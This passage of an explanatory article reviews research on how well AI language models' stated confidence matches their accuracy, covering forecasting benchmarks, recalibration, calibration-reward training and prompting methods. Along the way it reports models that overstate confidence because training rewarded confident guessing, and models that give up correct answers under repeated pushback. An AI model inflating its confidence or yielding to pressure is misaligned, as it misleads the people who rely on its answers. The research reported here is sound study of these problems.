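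Forecasting is closest to the buyer's problem, and models do much better at it. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench scores predictions of real events and compares models with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.101 for GPT-4.5, then the best model tested, and 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better). Its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* suggests that the gap had probably closed by July 2026. That comparison relies on extrapolation, because the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024.

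Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' work and so has an interest in the result, disputes that models have caught up. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points to questions taken from prediction markets, where the best AI scored about 0.059 and superforecasters about 0.039. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, notes that forecasters see the market price for each of these questions, and that no forecaster, human or AI, has reliably beaten it. A model could therefore score well by copying the price, but the buyer has no market price to copy for her delivery. Brier scores also combine calibration with discrimination, so these results don't show how well calibrated the forecasts are.

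### Why stated confidence runs high

Much of the overconfidence seems to come from post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared six models before and after post-training, using token probabilities to measure confidence. Post-training raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 percentage points but also ECE by 13 points. Putting the questions in chat format added nearly 3 more. For the smaller of two Qwen3 models, ECE rose from 0.04 to 0.24. One explanation from earlier research is that the reward models used to grade answers during post-training tend to score confident answers higher, whether or not they are right.

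Grading can also encourage guessing. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of guessing an answer correctly. If a right answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, guessing earns an average of 0.1 points more than admitting ignorance. A confident guess also earns as much as a hesitant one.

Damani and colleagues used this kind of reward to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several passages. On HotpotQA, the model's ECE fell from 0.53 to 0.37, but mainly because its accuracy rose from 40% to 63%. Its AUROC was only 0.50. On six other sets of questions, its accuracy hardly changed but its ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

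Models are also more confident in answers that appear to be their own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed each model the same answer twice, once as its own reply and once as part of the user's message, and asked how likely it was to be correct. Stated confidence averaged 18 percentage points higher when the answer appeared as the model's own. The difference ranged from under 2 points for the larger Llama 3.1 model to 35 for the larger Qwen3. Pasting the model's answer into a new message, as if the user had written it, before asking for a confidence estimate might therefore help.

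### A better signal inside the model

Overconfident models may still contain accurate information about their own reliability. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, had small open models answer each question 50 times to measure how often they were right. They fitted a linear formula to predict this success rate from a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing the question. For one model, the predictions had a correlation of 0.80 with actual accuracy, although nobody had asked the model about its confidence.

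A second formula, which predicted the confidence the model would state, used an almost unrelated pattern of activations. The cosine similarity between the two patterns was below 0.04, where 1 means they point the same way and 0 means they are unrelated. So the models seem to compute a fairly good estimate of their reliability and then state a confidence that barely depends on it.

Asking for an answer and a confidence rating in the same reply made the rating match accuracy less well. In a related measurement, the similarity between confidence and accuracy reached 0.26 when the model only rated its confidence. When it also had to solve the problem, the similarity fell as low as −0.63, meaning the two patterns were largely opposite. The buyer might therefore get a better confidence rating by asking for it separately, though this may not hold for larger models.

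Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the components of two even smaller models that raise stated confidence. They took questions that a model had answered wrongly with high confidence, swapped in the correct answer, and traced which components responded. A small group accounted for most of the inflation, and adjusting ten of them cut one model's ECE from 0.49 to 0.11.

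In the other model, the strongest intervention cut ECE from 0.57 to 0.02, with a Brier score of 0.161. A milder one left ECE at 0.06 but had a better Brier score, 0.146, apparently because the stronger intervention made confidence scores less able to separate right answers from wrong ones. All of these methods require access to the model's internals, which users of a commercial service won't have.

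### Recalibration with Platt scaling

Recalibration needs only a record of past answers. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) treats getting a confidence and correcting it as separate steps, so recalibration can follow any of the four methods above. One standard technique is Platt scaling. With the buyer's twenty deliveries from the previous section, it works like this:

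1. List each past answer's stated confidence and whether the answer was right. Nine of the ten answers at 90% were right, and five of the ten at 70%.
2. Convert each confidence p to log-odds, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)). This turns 90% into 2.20 and 70% into 0.85.
3. Find the values of a and b that make the recorded outcomes most likely under this formula:

   corrected confidence = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a × log-odds + b))

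For the buyer's record, a is 1.63 and b is −1.38. With these values, the formula leaves a stated 90% in a new answer unchanged, but lowers 80% to 71% and 70% to 50%.

Twenty answers are far too few in practice, and the buyer should test the formula on deliveries she didn't use to fit it. She may also need to refit it when the developer updates the model or when she starts asking about a different kind of supplier.

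Platt scaling keeps answers in the same order as long as its slope *a* is positive, so it can't improve discrimination. If a model says 99% every time, recalibration can only replace that with another constant. Platt scaling also doesn't always fix calibration. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026) tested it with a small Llama model on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt people into common misconceptions. Platt scaling lowered ECE only from 0.386 to 0.363, while temperature scaling, a simpler method that adjusts one number, lowered it to 0.154. AUROC was 0.794 throughout.

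Structured answers therefore need to do more than lower every confidence by the same amount. If listing risks only makes a model subtract ten points from each confidence, the buyer could get the same benefit from a formula without reading the list.

### Training with a Brier-score reward

Training can improve discrimination as well as calibration. Damani and colleagues call their method RLCR, for "reinforcement learning with calibration rewards". The model gives an answer and a confidence q, and receives this reward:

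reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A right answer given with 90% confidence scores 1 − 0.01 = 0.99, and a wrong one scores −0.81. A wrong answer given with 10% confidence scores −0.01.

Unlike the Brier score alone, this reward gives the model no incentive to offer an absurd answer with 0% confidence. If an answer has probability p of being right, the model maximizes its expected reward by stating a confidence of q = p, which gives p − p(1 − p) = p². Since p² grows with p, the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true probability.

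Replacing the Brier score with a logarithmic score, which is also proper, would sometimes reward the model more for a deliberately wrong answer than for its best attempt. An answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a certainly wrong answer at 0% confidence would earn 0.

Damani and colleagues compared RLCR with ordinary training that rewards only right answers. The other question sets in the table are the six that the model hadn't trained on:

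| Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | ECE on other question sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Ordinary training | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 |

RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA with almost no loss of accuracy. On unfamiliar questions, it halved the error to 21 points. The reader needs to see only an answer and a confidence score, but the model writes a short analysis of its uncertainty before giving the score, which may account for some of the improvement.

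*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results with a reward of 2p − p² for a right answer and −p² for a wrong one, where p is the stated confidence. This equals RLCR's reward, since 1 − (1 − p)² = 2p − p². Training cut ECE from 0.383 to 0.049 and the Brier score from 0.504 to 0.166, while accuracy rose from 34.5% to 35.8%. The share of the model's wrong answers that were errors of knowledge or reasoning made with more than 70% confidence fell from 89% to 4%.

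The method has trouble with models that almost never state low confidence before training. It reinforces the better of a model's own replies, so it can't reward a "30%" that the model never tries. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* found that three models stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than one in twenty replies. After RLCR training on mathematics, one of them, Qwen3-8B, still mostly used a few high values. Its accuracy was 39 points lower on a hard set of problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only about 10 points lower.

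To fix this, the study trains the model to use the whole range of confidence levels before RLCR begins. It samples 50 replies to each question and gives each reply a new confidence, halfway between the model's success rate on that question and either 1 if the reply was right or 0 if it was wrong. The model then trains on a selection of these replies in which every confidence level appears equally often. RLCR alone cut ECE on mathematics from 0.34 to 0.14, and adding the extra stage cut it to 0.09. On other subjects, RLCR alone cut ECE from 0.47 to 0.31, and adding the extra stage cut it to 0.18.

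## Asking the model to look for flaws before it states its confidence

The buyer's structured answer gave "Yes, 90%" first and mentioned the risks of customs and strikes afterwards. A model writes its reply in order, so risks listed after the number can't change the number. If the buyer wants the risks to inform the number, she has to ask for them first. If this worked, it would be an easy way to get better-calibrated confidence from any model, because it takes no training and no record of past answers.

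### A bug hunt before the estimate

Kaddour and colleagues tested this on 100 programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro, which require changing an average of 107 lines across four files. GPT-5.2-Codex solved 35% of the tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 27% and Gemini 3 Pro solved 22%. A second copy of each model then reviewed that model's solutions and estimated the probability that each was correct. The reviewer could read and search the code but couldn't run the tests.

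In the standard review, the model examined the solution and gave its estimate. In the adversarial review, the model was given the job of finding problems, such as edge cases and failure modes, and had to look for them before giving its estimate.

| Model | Review | Overconfidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Standard | 39 points | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Bug hunt | 26 points | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.55 |
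| Gemini 3 Pro | Standard | 55 points | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Bug hunt | 40 points | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Standard | 34 points | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.55 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Bug hunt | 20 points | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.64 |

The bug hunt improved ECE and the Brier score for all three models. The share of failed solutions that got a confidence of 70% or more was 72% in the standard review and 45% with the bug hunt.

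In one task, for example, the solution was supposed to make a library website return an extra book identifier. The standard reviewer saw a plausible one-line addition and gave it an 85% chance of being correct. The bug hunter read further, found that another part of the program would leave the identifier out of the response, and gave it 25%. The solution failed. But on another failed solution, the bug hunter found only minor concerns and still gave 85%, compared with 92% in the standard review.

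Even after the bug hunt, all three Brier scores were worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time.

### Lowering every estimate, or mainly the wrong ones

These models were far too confident, so anything that made them gloomier would have improved their ECE. To see why that matters, suppose a model says "Yes, 90%" about twenty deliveries, of which twelve arrive on time and eight are late. The buyer then has it list risks first. Here are two things that might happen:

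- **The same drop everywhere.** The model now says 60% for all twenty.
- **A bigger drop for late deliveries.** The model says 80% for ten deliveries, of which eight arrive on time, and 40% for the other ten, of which four do.

| | Average drop when on time | Average drop when late | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No list (90% every time) | – | – | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Same drop everywhere | 30 points | 30 points | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
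| Bigger drop when late | 23 points | 40 points | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |

Both cases have perfect ECE and an average confidence of 60%, but only the second lets the buyer use the numbers to decide which ten deliveries most need a backup order.

Kaddour and colleagues made the same comparison for their reviewers. GPT's confidence fell by 11 points on working solutions and 12 on failed ones, so looking for bugs gave it essentially no new information. Recalibrating its standard estimates with Platt scaling worked far better, with an ECE of 0.01 instead of 0.30. The low ECE is less impressive than it looks, because AUROC stayed at 0.58 and the corrected estimates were probably all fairly close to GPT's 35% success rate.

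The other two models did better. Gemini's confidence fell by 5 points on working solutions and 18 on failed ones, and Claude's fell by 8 and 16, as one would hope if the reviewers were finding real bugs. But neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.18 for Gemini and 0.09 for Claude). Gemini had only 22 working solutions and Claude had 27, so a larger study would be needed to settle the question.

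A model can also grow more doubtful without getting better at telling its successes from its failures. In another part of the study, a copy of the model watched the programming as it happened and estimated the chance of success. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, which was below its true success rate. Over that period, ECE improved from 0.31 to 0.21, which on its own would suggest that Claude was getting better at judging its work, but AUROC dropped from 0.62 to 0.52.

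A mechanical rule did almost as well as asking GPT to look for bugs. The researchers used the lower of two estimates, one from the standard review and one that GPT had made before anyone attempted the task. This cut ECE from 0.42 to 0.32.

### Premortems and other forecasting prompts

The buyer is asking about a delivery that hasn't happened yet, whereas a reviewer can find a bug in code that already exists. Her question is closer to the forecasting questions that Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) used in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*. They gave four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 100 questions from ForecastBench about events up to the end of 2024. They asked only for a probability in the control prompt, and added to or reworded that prompt in 37 others, for example by telling the model to reason step by step.

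Four of the prompts resembled parts of a structured answer. One was a premortem, a request for the model to imagine how things turned out and explain why. The others were a request for pros and cons, a request for the sources of uncertainty, and a warning to be "cautious of overconfidence".

The researchers analyzed the results in two ways, both planned in advance. The main analysis allowed for differences between questions and between models. The simpler one treated every forecast as independent. Negative numbers mean a better Brier score than the control:

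| Prompt | Change in Brier score, main analysis | Change in Brier score, simpler analysis | p-value, simpler analysis | p-value after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premortem | −0.008 | −0.013 | 0.019 | 0.089 |
| Pros and cons | −0.009 | −0.014 | 0.016 | 0.086 |
| Sources of uncertainty | −0.005 | −0.010 | 0.061 | 0.151 |
| Overconfidence warning | 0.000 | −0.004 | 0.215 | 0.362 |

None of the four prompts made a significant difference in the main analysis. In the simpler analysis, the premortem and the pros-and-cons prompts passed the usual threshold of 0.05, but only before correcting for the number of prompts tested. Without that correction, about two of 37 useless prompts would appear significant by chance.

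Another reason to doubt the premortem's small gain is that having the model merely repeat the question before answering improved the Brier score by 0.011 in the simpler analysis, nearly as much as the premortem did. Perhaps writing almost anything first helps a little, or perhaps the control prompt, which was the baseline for every other prompt, scored badly by chance.

The premortem also didn't make the models more cautious. Their forecasts were on average 15.4 percentage points away from 50%, compared with 13.4 for the control. The wording may explain this. In a combined prompt from the researchers' second study, the premortem part asks the model to imagine that the event definitely happened and explain why, then do the same for the event definitely not happening. A convincing explanation for one outcome could easily offset a convincing explanation for the other. More extreme forecasts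 aren't necessarily worse, though, and these had a slightly better Brier score.

The second study added two early reasoning models, o1 and o1-mini, and tried longer prompts. One prompt, written by experienced human forecasters, came very close to asking for assumptions. It told the model to name two or three statements that, if true, would make the event more or less likely, give new odds for the event under each, and then settle on a final forecast. This was the only prompt in the second study with a significant effect in the main analysis, and it made the Brier score worse by 0.023. Current models may well handle such instructions better, but this result is evidence against the idea that spelling out conditions automatically improves a forecast.

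The only prompts that may have helped were those that asked how often similar things had happened before. Starting from that frequency improved the Brier score by 0.016 in the simpler analysis, and the improvement remained significant after the correction, but the main analysis found no significant effect. The buyer might therefore do at least as well by first asking how often this supplier has delivered late as by asking what could go wrong this time.

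### Models that review their own reasoning

Researchers tried asking for supporting material before they tried asking for flaws. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-and-Reflection (FaR) Improves Confidence Calibration of Large Language Models*, had a version of GPT-3 list relevant facts and their sources and reflect on them before answering. This reduced ECE by 23.5%. Confidence was 13.2% lower on average when the reply voiced a concern, such as a lack of evidence. The model may have been both less confident and more likely to voice concerns on harder questions, so this doesn't show that voicing a concern lowered its confidence.

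This is weak support for structured answers today. The researchers measured confidence from token probabilities and P(True) because the model's stated confidence was so poor. When they had the model write down knowledge about the question without the reflection step, calibration got worse, with ECE rising from 0.30 to 0.33. A list of assumptions could have the same effect if it reads like a list of reasons to believe the answer.

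Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, tested a more critical version on reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. It has two stages:

1. The model answers a question and states its confidence.
2. In a new session, the model reads the earlier reasoning and answer, and gives a new confidence. It may not change the answer.

The researchers call this introspective uncertainty quantification. They tried three versions of the second prompt: a neutral one, one that told the model to find flaws, and one that told it to find flaws but didn't show it the earlier confidence.

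In one example, the model was asked when the artist Jasper Johns commissioned a "splash piece" from the sculptor Richard Serra. It answered 1961 with 75% confidence, but the correct year was 1969. When it reviewed its answer, it identified the date as a guess based on rough biographical details and lowered its confidence to 20%.

On average across three models and three question sets, the neutral prompt made ECE slightly worse, and both flaw-finding prompts improved it. The improvement was largest on SimpleQA, the hardest set. On StrategyQA, where the models were more often right, hiding the earlier confidence made the reviewers harsher and ECE slightly worse.

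The results also differed by model. OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 became better calibrated, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet became worse. Before the review, Claude had been the best calibrated model in the study and o3-mini the worst. Claude's overconfidence increased, and since the answers were fixed, its confidence must have gone up after it looked for flaws. Mei and colleagues note that people also sometimes become more confident without good reason when they go back over their reasoning.

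The study measured expected calibration error (ECE) and the largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any group of answers. Neither measure can show whether o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 got better at identifying their wrong answers or just lowered their confidence in every answer.

Letting a model reason for longer doesn't replace asking it to look for flaws. Mei and colleagues found that longer reasoning improved calibration when it also improved accuracy, as it did on graduate-level science questions. On SimpleQA, it raised accuracy only slightly and considerably increased expected calibration error (ECE), because the models became more confident in their wrong answers.

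Considering the other side can at least slow the rise in a model's confidence. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025), models debated each other and estimated their chances of winning throughout. Only one side can win, so those estimates should average 50%. In most versions of the experiment, confidence rose by 10 to 11 percentage points during the debate. When models were told to also consider why their opponent might win, it rose by only 3 points, from 67% to 70%, but they still ended 20 points too confident.

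A model asked to look for flaws may be unable to find some of its mistakes. *Stable Miscalibration in Large Language Models* (Okutomi, 2026) measured how much the internal states of three open models shifted under small disturbances. Self-critical prompts made those states steadier. But confident wrong answers weren't clearly less steady than confident right ones, which suggests that some false beliefs can be as stable in a model as true ones. If the model has wrong information about how long customs takes, for example, it may not list customs as a risk.

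### Too much weight on criticism

A model that does find a flaw may overreact to it. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked models to choose between two possible latitudes for a city. They then told the model what a second model had answered and how accurate that model was. They had invented the second model, which let them control the advice.

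With two options, it's easy to work out how much the advice should matter. Suppose a model is 80% sure of its answer, and an adviser that is right 70% of the time disagrees. By Bayes' rule, its confidence should fall to:

(0.8 × 0.3) ÷ (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.24 ÷ 0.38 = 63%

When the researchers hid Gemma 3 12B's first answer from it, opposing advice moved the Google model's confidence by an average of 2.58 times the correct amount. In this example, its confidence would fall from 80% to about 37%, and it would switch to the other answer. Supporting advice moved its confidence by 1.10 times the correct amount. GPT-4o also gave opposing advice too much weight.

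Showing the model its own earlier answer had the opposite effect, raising its confidence. With no advice, Gemma was about 21 points overconfident when its answer was visible and almost perfectly calibrated when it was hidden. With opposing advice, the two biases partly cancelled out, leaving Gemma 9 points overconfident when its answer was visible, compared with 30 points underconfident when it was hidden. Gemma wasn't reading risks it had listed itself, but the results suggest that the outcome of a review may depend as much on how the prompt presents the answer as on the flaws the model finds.

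Code review shows the same danger on a larger scale. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, asked five models whether programs met their requirements. The models rejected more correct programs when they also had to explain what was wrong and propose a fix. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, repeated the study with six current models and found a much smaller effect. Some of the original "correct" programs contained bugs, and some of the tests had never actually run. With corrected labels, this was the result:

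| What the reviewer gives | Correct programs it rejects | Buggy programs it accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 3.7% | 1.0% |
| Verdict, explanation and fix | 5.9% | 0.8% |

The longer review made the models reject correct code more often but hardly changed how many bugs they missed. They had little room to improve there, since they already caught 99% of the buggy programs when giving only a verdict. The models also gave their verdict before their explanation, so these studies show the effect of expecting to justify a rejection and don't test what happens when a model lists flaws first.

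Criticism can also change a model's answer with little effect on its stated confidence. In *Geometric Parrots* (2026), models that can interpret images answered questions about space and physics and then faced pushback. Repeating the same assertion three times was enough to make a model abandon a correct answer. Yet no model's average stated confidence moved by more than 8 percentage points in any version of the test. A reader who saw only the final answer and its confidence could not tell that the model had changed its answer. This is a good reason to keep the answer fixed during a review, as Mei and colleagues did, and to consider any proposed change separately.

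### Training with a written analysis

Prompting may underrate written analysis, because a model might have to learn how to use it. RLCR, the training method from the previous section, includes such an analysis. Damani and colleagues checked how much of the improvement comes from the analysis by switching it off in the trained model. They also added it to a model whose training had rewarded only right answers:

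| Training reward | Written analysis | Reply length on HotpotQA | ECE on HotpotQA | ECE on other question sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | No | 92 tokens | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Right answers only | Yes | 224 tokens | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| Right answers and accurate confidence (RLCR) | No | 113 tokens | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| Right answers and accurate confidence (RLCR) | Yes | 249 tokens | 0.03 | 0.21 |

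The analysis lowered ECE in every comparison, by 0.03 to 0.07. Changing the reward lowered it much more. Even without the analysis, the RLCR model was far better calibrated than the ordinary model with it.

This comparison comes closer than any other in these training studies to isolating the effect of the analysis, but the RLCR model wrote an analysis throughout training and went without one only during testing. It may have retained something it learned from writing analyses, or it may have done badly because answering without one was unfamiliar. A cleaner experiment would train one model with the analysis and another without it. The comparison also leaves out AUROC, so it doesn't show whether the analysis improved discrimination.

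The quality of the analysis may matter. In the same study, the researchers trained one model on 500 examples of uncertainty analysis written by DeepSeek R1, a stronger model, before RLCR training on mathematics. Its AUROC on mathematics was 0.78, compared with 0.67 for RLCR alone, and its ECE was 0.08, compared with 0.10. But its accuracy on other subjects was 7 points lower, perhaps because the extra training erased some of what it had learned earlier.

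Writing several analyses of the same answer and averaging the resulting confidence scores helped only modestly, because most of the analyses led to similar scores. A buyer who doubts the model's first list of risks probably won't learn much by asking for five more lists.

*CritiCal* (2025) also found that models trained on written critiques of confidence were significantly better calibrated than models only prompted to critique themselves. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, compared reward functions and found that the choice of reward alone can make a model lean toward overconfidence or underconfidence.

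### When the extra step is worth its cost

In Kaddour and colleagues' experiment, a standard review cost $0.23 and a bug hunt cost $0.52. The extra 29 cents is trivial compared with the cost of a production line stopping for lack of a part, but it matters more to a company that checks a million answers a day.

If the buyer has a decent record of past answers, she should first use it to recalibrate the model's confidence, and add the search for flaws only if it also helps separate right answers from wrong ones. She can check this on her past deliveries by comparing how much the search lowers confidence for those that arrived on time and those that were late.

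Without such a record, asking the model to look for flaws first is worth trying on hard questions, where models tend to be much too confident, but not on easy ones. Claude Fable 5 was already underconfident on the chart-reading quiz in the previous section, so lowering its confidence further would have made its calibration worse.

Presenting the model's answer as if the user had written it improved calibration by up to 26% in tests by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, and this method is easy to combine with a search for flaws. The buyer can paste the answer into a new conversation, leave out the original confidence, and ask for flaws before asking for a numerical confidence rating.

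The list of flaws may be more useful than the confidence number that follows it. At Farrag's corrected rates, if 10 of every 100 programs have a bug, asking for explanations and fixes across 5,000 programs would catch about one more bug than asking for verdicts alone, and would wrongly reject about 100 more correct programs. That is a very poor way to improve verdicts. But the request would also produce about 460 fixes that pass the tests, and according to other models that checked the explanations, 99.5% of those for correctly rejected programs identified the actual bug. A programmer can run a proposed fix to see whether it works, much as the buyer can phone the customs broker.

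## Asking for several possible answers instead of one

A model can name other answers that might be right instead of looking for flaws in its own. If only one of the answers can be right, their probabilities can't add up to more than 100%, so giving some probability to a plausible alternative leaves less for the model's preferred answer.

A yes/no question has only one rival, so the buyer should ask when the part will arrive. Suppose a model rates three possible answers in separate conversations:

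| Answer | Stated confidence | Divided by the total |
|---|---|---|
| By 1 March | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| 2 to 8 March | 0.6 | 0.30 |
| After 8 March | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Total | 2.0 | 1.00 |

The part will arrive in exactly one of these periods, so the probabilities should add up to 1. Normalising them, which means dividing each by their total, cuts the 90% to 45%.

Unlike Platt scaling, normalising can give different probabilities for two suppliers whose top answers both got 90%. If the model gives the answers for another supplier 0.9, 0.1 and 0.05, the 90% only drops to 0.9 ÷ 1.05 = 86%. This difference only helps if the model gives the other answers higher probabilities when its top answer is more likely to be wrong.

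### Top-k prompting

In top-k prompting, the model gives its k best guesses in one reply, with a probability for each, and the guess with the highest probability counts as its answer. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (Wang, Ma and Liu, 2025) compares top-k prompting, using two guesses, with asking for a single answer and a confidence level. It also tests a fuller version in which the model lists every possible answer and makes the probabilities add up to 100%. On open-ended questions, the list includes "None of the above" to cover answers the model hasn't thought of.

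They used three sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly medical and academic, and two open-ended sets. These are the results for the strongest and weakest of the four models in their main comparison:

| Model | What it gives | ECE, multiple choice | AUROC, multiple choice | ECE, open-ended | AUROC, open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | One answer | 0.26 | 0.65 | 0.28 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4.1 | Two guesses | 0.18 | 0.73 | 0.19 | 0.71 |
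| GPT-4.1 | Every answer | 0.14 | 0.76 | 0.10 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-4B | One answer | 0.43 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3-4B | Two guesses | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3-4B | Every answer | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.68 |

Accuracy hardly changed. GPT-4.1 became less overconfident and better at separating right answers from wrong ones, which the bug hunt in the previous section didn't clearly achieve. For Qwen3-4B, nearly all of the gain was in calibration.

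Much of the calibration gain comes from making the probabilities add up to 100%. Without that rule, GPT-4.1's ECE on multiple-choice questions rose from 0.14 to 0.22. When the researchers then divided each probability by the total, ECE fell to 0.11, slightly better than when the model followed the rule itself. On open-ended questions, though, dividing by the total afterwards made AUROC worse. Removing the "None of the above" option hurt the small model most, raising its ECE on open-ended questions from 0.33 to 0.50.

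Asking for several guesses doesn't always improve calibration. *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) reviews earlier work in which asking GPT-4 for four guesses instead of one lowered calibration error (ECE) on two sets of questions but raised it on a third.

Asking for several answers works particularly badly in mathematics, probably because a model works through a problem step by step to one result and rarely produces a serious alternative. On olympiad problems, listing every answer cut Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 73% to 67% and raised its ECE from 0.24 to 0.31. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Probability is Not Enough*, found a larger drop in accuracy for DeepSeek-V3.2 on four mathematics contests. It solved 57.5% of the problems when it only had to answer, 51.5% when it also stated a confidence, and 44.9% with top-k prompting. Top-k had a lower ECE than a single stated confidence (0.32 against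 0.40), but that improvement hardly justifies so many more wrong answers.

### Showing the model wrong answers

A researcher can also supply the alternative answers. In *Mind the Confidence Gap*, Chhikara (2025) had GPT-4o-mini write three plausible wrong answers to each of 4,326 questions from SimpleQA. Six models then answered every question twice, once unaided and once with a shuffled list of the right answer and the three wrong ones.

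With a list of possible answers, GPT-4o's expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.45 to 0.04, mostly because its answers were more accurate. Its accuracy rose from 35% to 73% because the right answer was on the list. From these figures, its average confidence can't have fallen by more than about 14 points. GPT-4o-mini also did much better with the list, but its ECE was still 0.32.

The distractors also did some harm. With the list, GPT-4o got 137 questions wrong that it had answered correctly without it, although the list helped on 1,569 others. The buyer can't use this method anyway, because the list has to include the correct delivery date, which she doesn't know.

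### DiNCo

Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, have the model generate the wrong answers itself. Their method, DiNCo ("distractor-normalized coherence"), relies on what they call suggestibility, the tendency of a model that has little information about a subject to accept whatever claim it is asked about. For example, if it has little information about when the actor Kang Ji-hwan was born, it might give 60% confidence to 1980 and, when asked separately, 60% to 1990.

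They checked this with 1,000 trivia questions. Qwen3-8B produced ten possible answers to each question and rated each one separately. The ratings added up to more, on average, for questions it had answered wrongly. A high total is therefore a warning sign, and DiNCo uses it as follows:

1. The model answers the question and produces several distractors.
2. It rates its answer and each distractor in a separate call, without seeing the others.
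3. A small language model checks how the answers relate. A distractor counts for less if it repeats another one or doesn't contradict the main answer.
4. The main answer's rating is divided by the weighted total, or left alone if the total is below 1.
5. The result is averaged with the share of repeated samples that give the same answer.

With the buyer's figures, step 4 gives 0.9 ÷ 2.0 = 0.45. If three of five repeated samples also said "by 1 March", the final confidence would be (0.45 + 0.60) ÷ 2 = 53%.

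The separate calls matter because a model given all the answers together can make its numbers add up to 100% even if they are guesses.

This is how DiNCo compared with other methods on 1,000 SimpleQA questions. All the methods that need several answers or calls had a budget of ten:

| Method | GPT-4.1 ECE | GPT-4.1 AUROC | Gemini 2.5 Flash ECE | Gemini 2.5 Flash AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.62 |
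| Top-k prompting | 0.34 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Repeated sampling | 0.22 | 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.75 |
| Token probability of the answer | 0.26 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.77 |
| DiNCo | 0.09 | 0.79 | 0.09 | 0.76 |
| DiNCo without token probabilities | 0.16 | 0.61 | 0.08 | 0.70 |

DiNCo was clearly better calibrated than top-k prompting, which left Gemini worse calibrated than P(True) did. But for Gemini, the token probability of the answer was about as good as DiNCo, without the distractors that DiNCo uses.

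The last row is the most relevant to a buyer using a commercial service that doesn't show token probabilities. In that row, DiNCo had a lower ECE than repeated sampling but was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. For GPT-4.1, both methods had a Brier score of 0.25, no better than always giving 50% confidence.

DiNCo did better with small open models. For Qwen3-8B on trivia questions, it had an ECE of 0.10, compared with 0.24 for P(True), and an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.82. It took about a third more computation than ten repeated samples, but even 100 repeated samples didn't match it.

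### Multi-answer RLCR

Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, train a model to give several answers with a confidence in each. They extend RLCR, the training method that rewards a model for right answers and accurate confidence. For a list of K answers, the reward is:

reward = number of right answers − (1/K) × Σ (qᵢ − cᵢ)²

As before, q is the confidence in an answer, and c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. In one example, the model gave tuberculosis 40%, pneumonia 30% and bronchitis 30%. If only pneumonia were right, the reward would be 1 − (0.16 + 0.49 + 0.09) ÷ 3 = 0.75.

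They trained Qwen3-8B to give three answers on each of three tasks: diagnosing patients from brief descriptions, answering HotpotQA questions with some of the necessary text removed, and writing short programs. To compare the methods, they looked at the confidence in the first answer on the list:

| Task | Training | First answer right | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | Single-answer RLCR | 55% | 0.02 | 0.24 |
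| Diagnosis | Multi-answer RLCR | 43% | 0.01 | 0.24 |
| HotpotQA | Single-answer RLCR | 17% | 0.13 | 0.16 |
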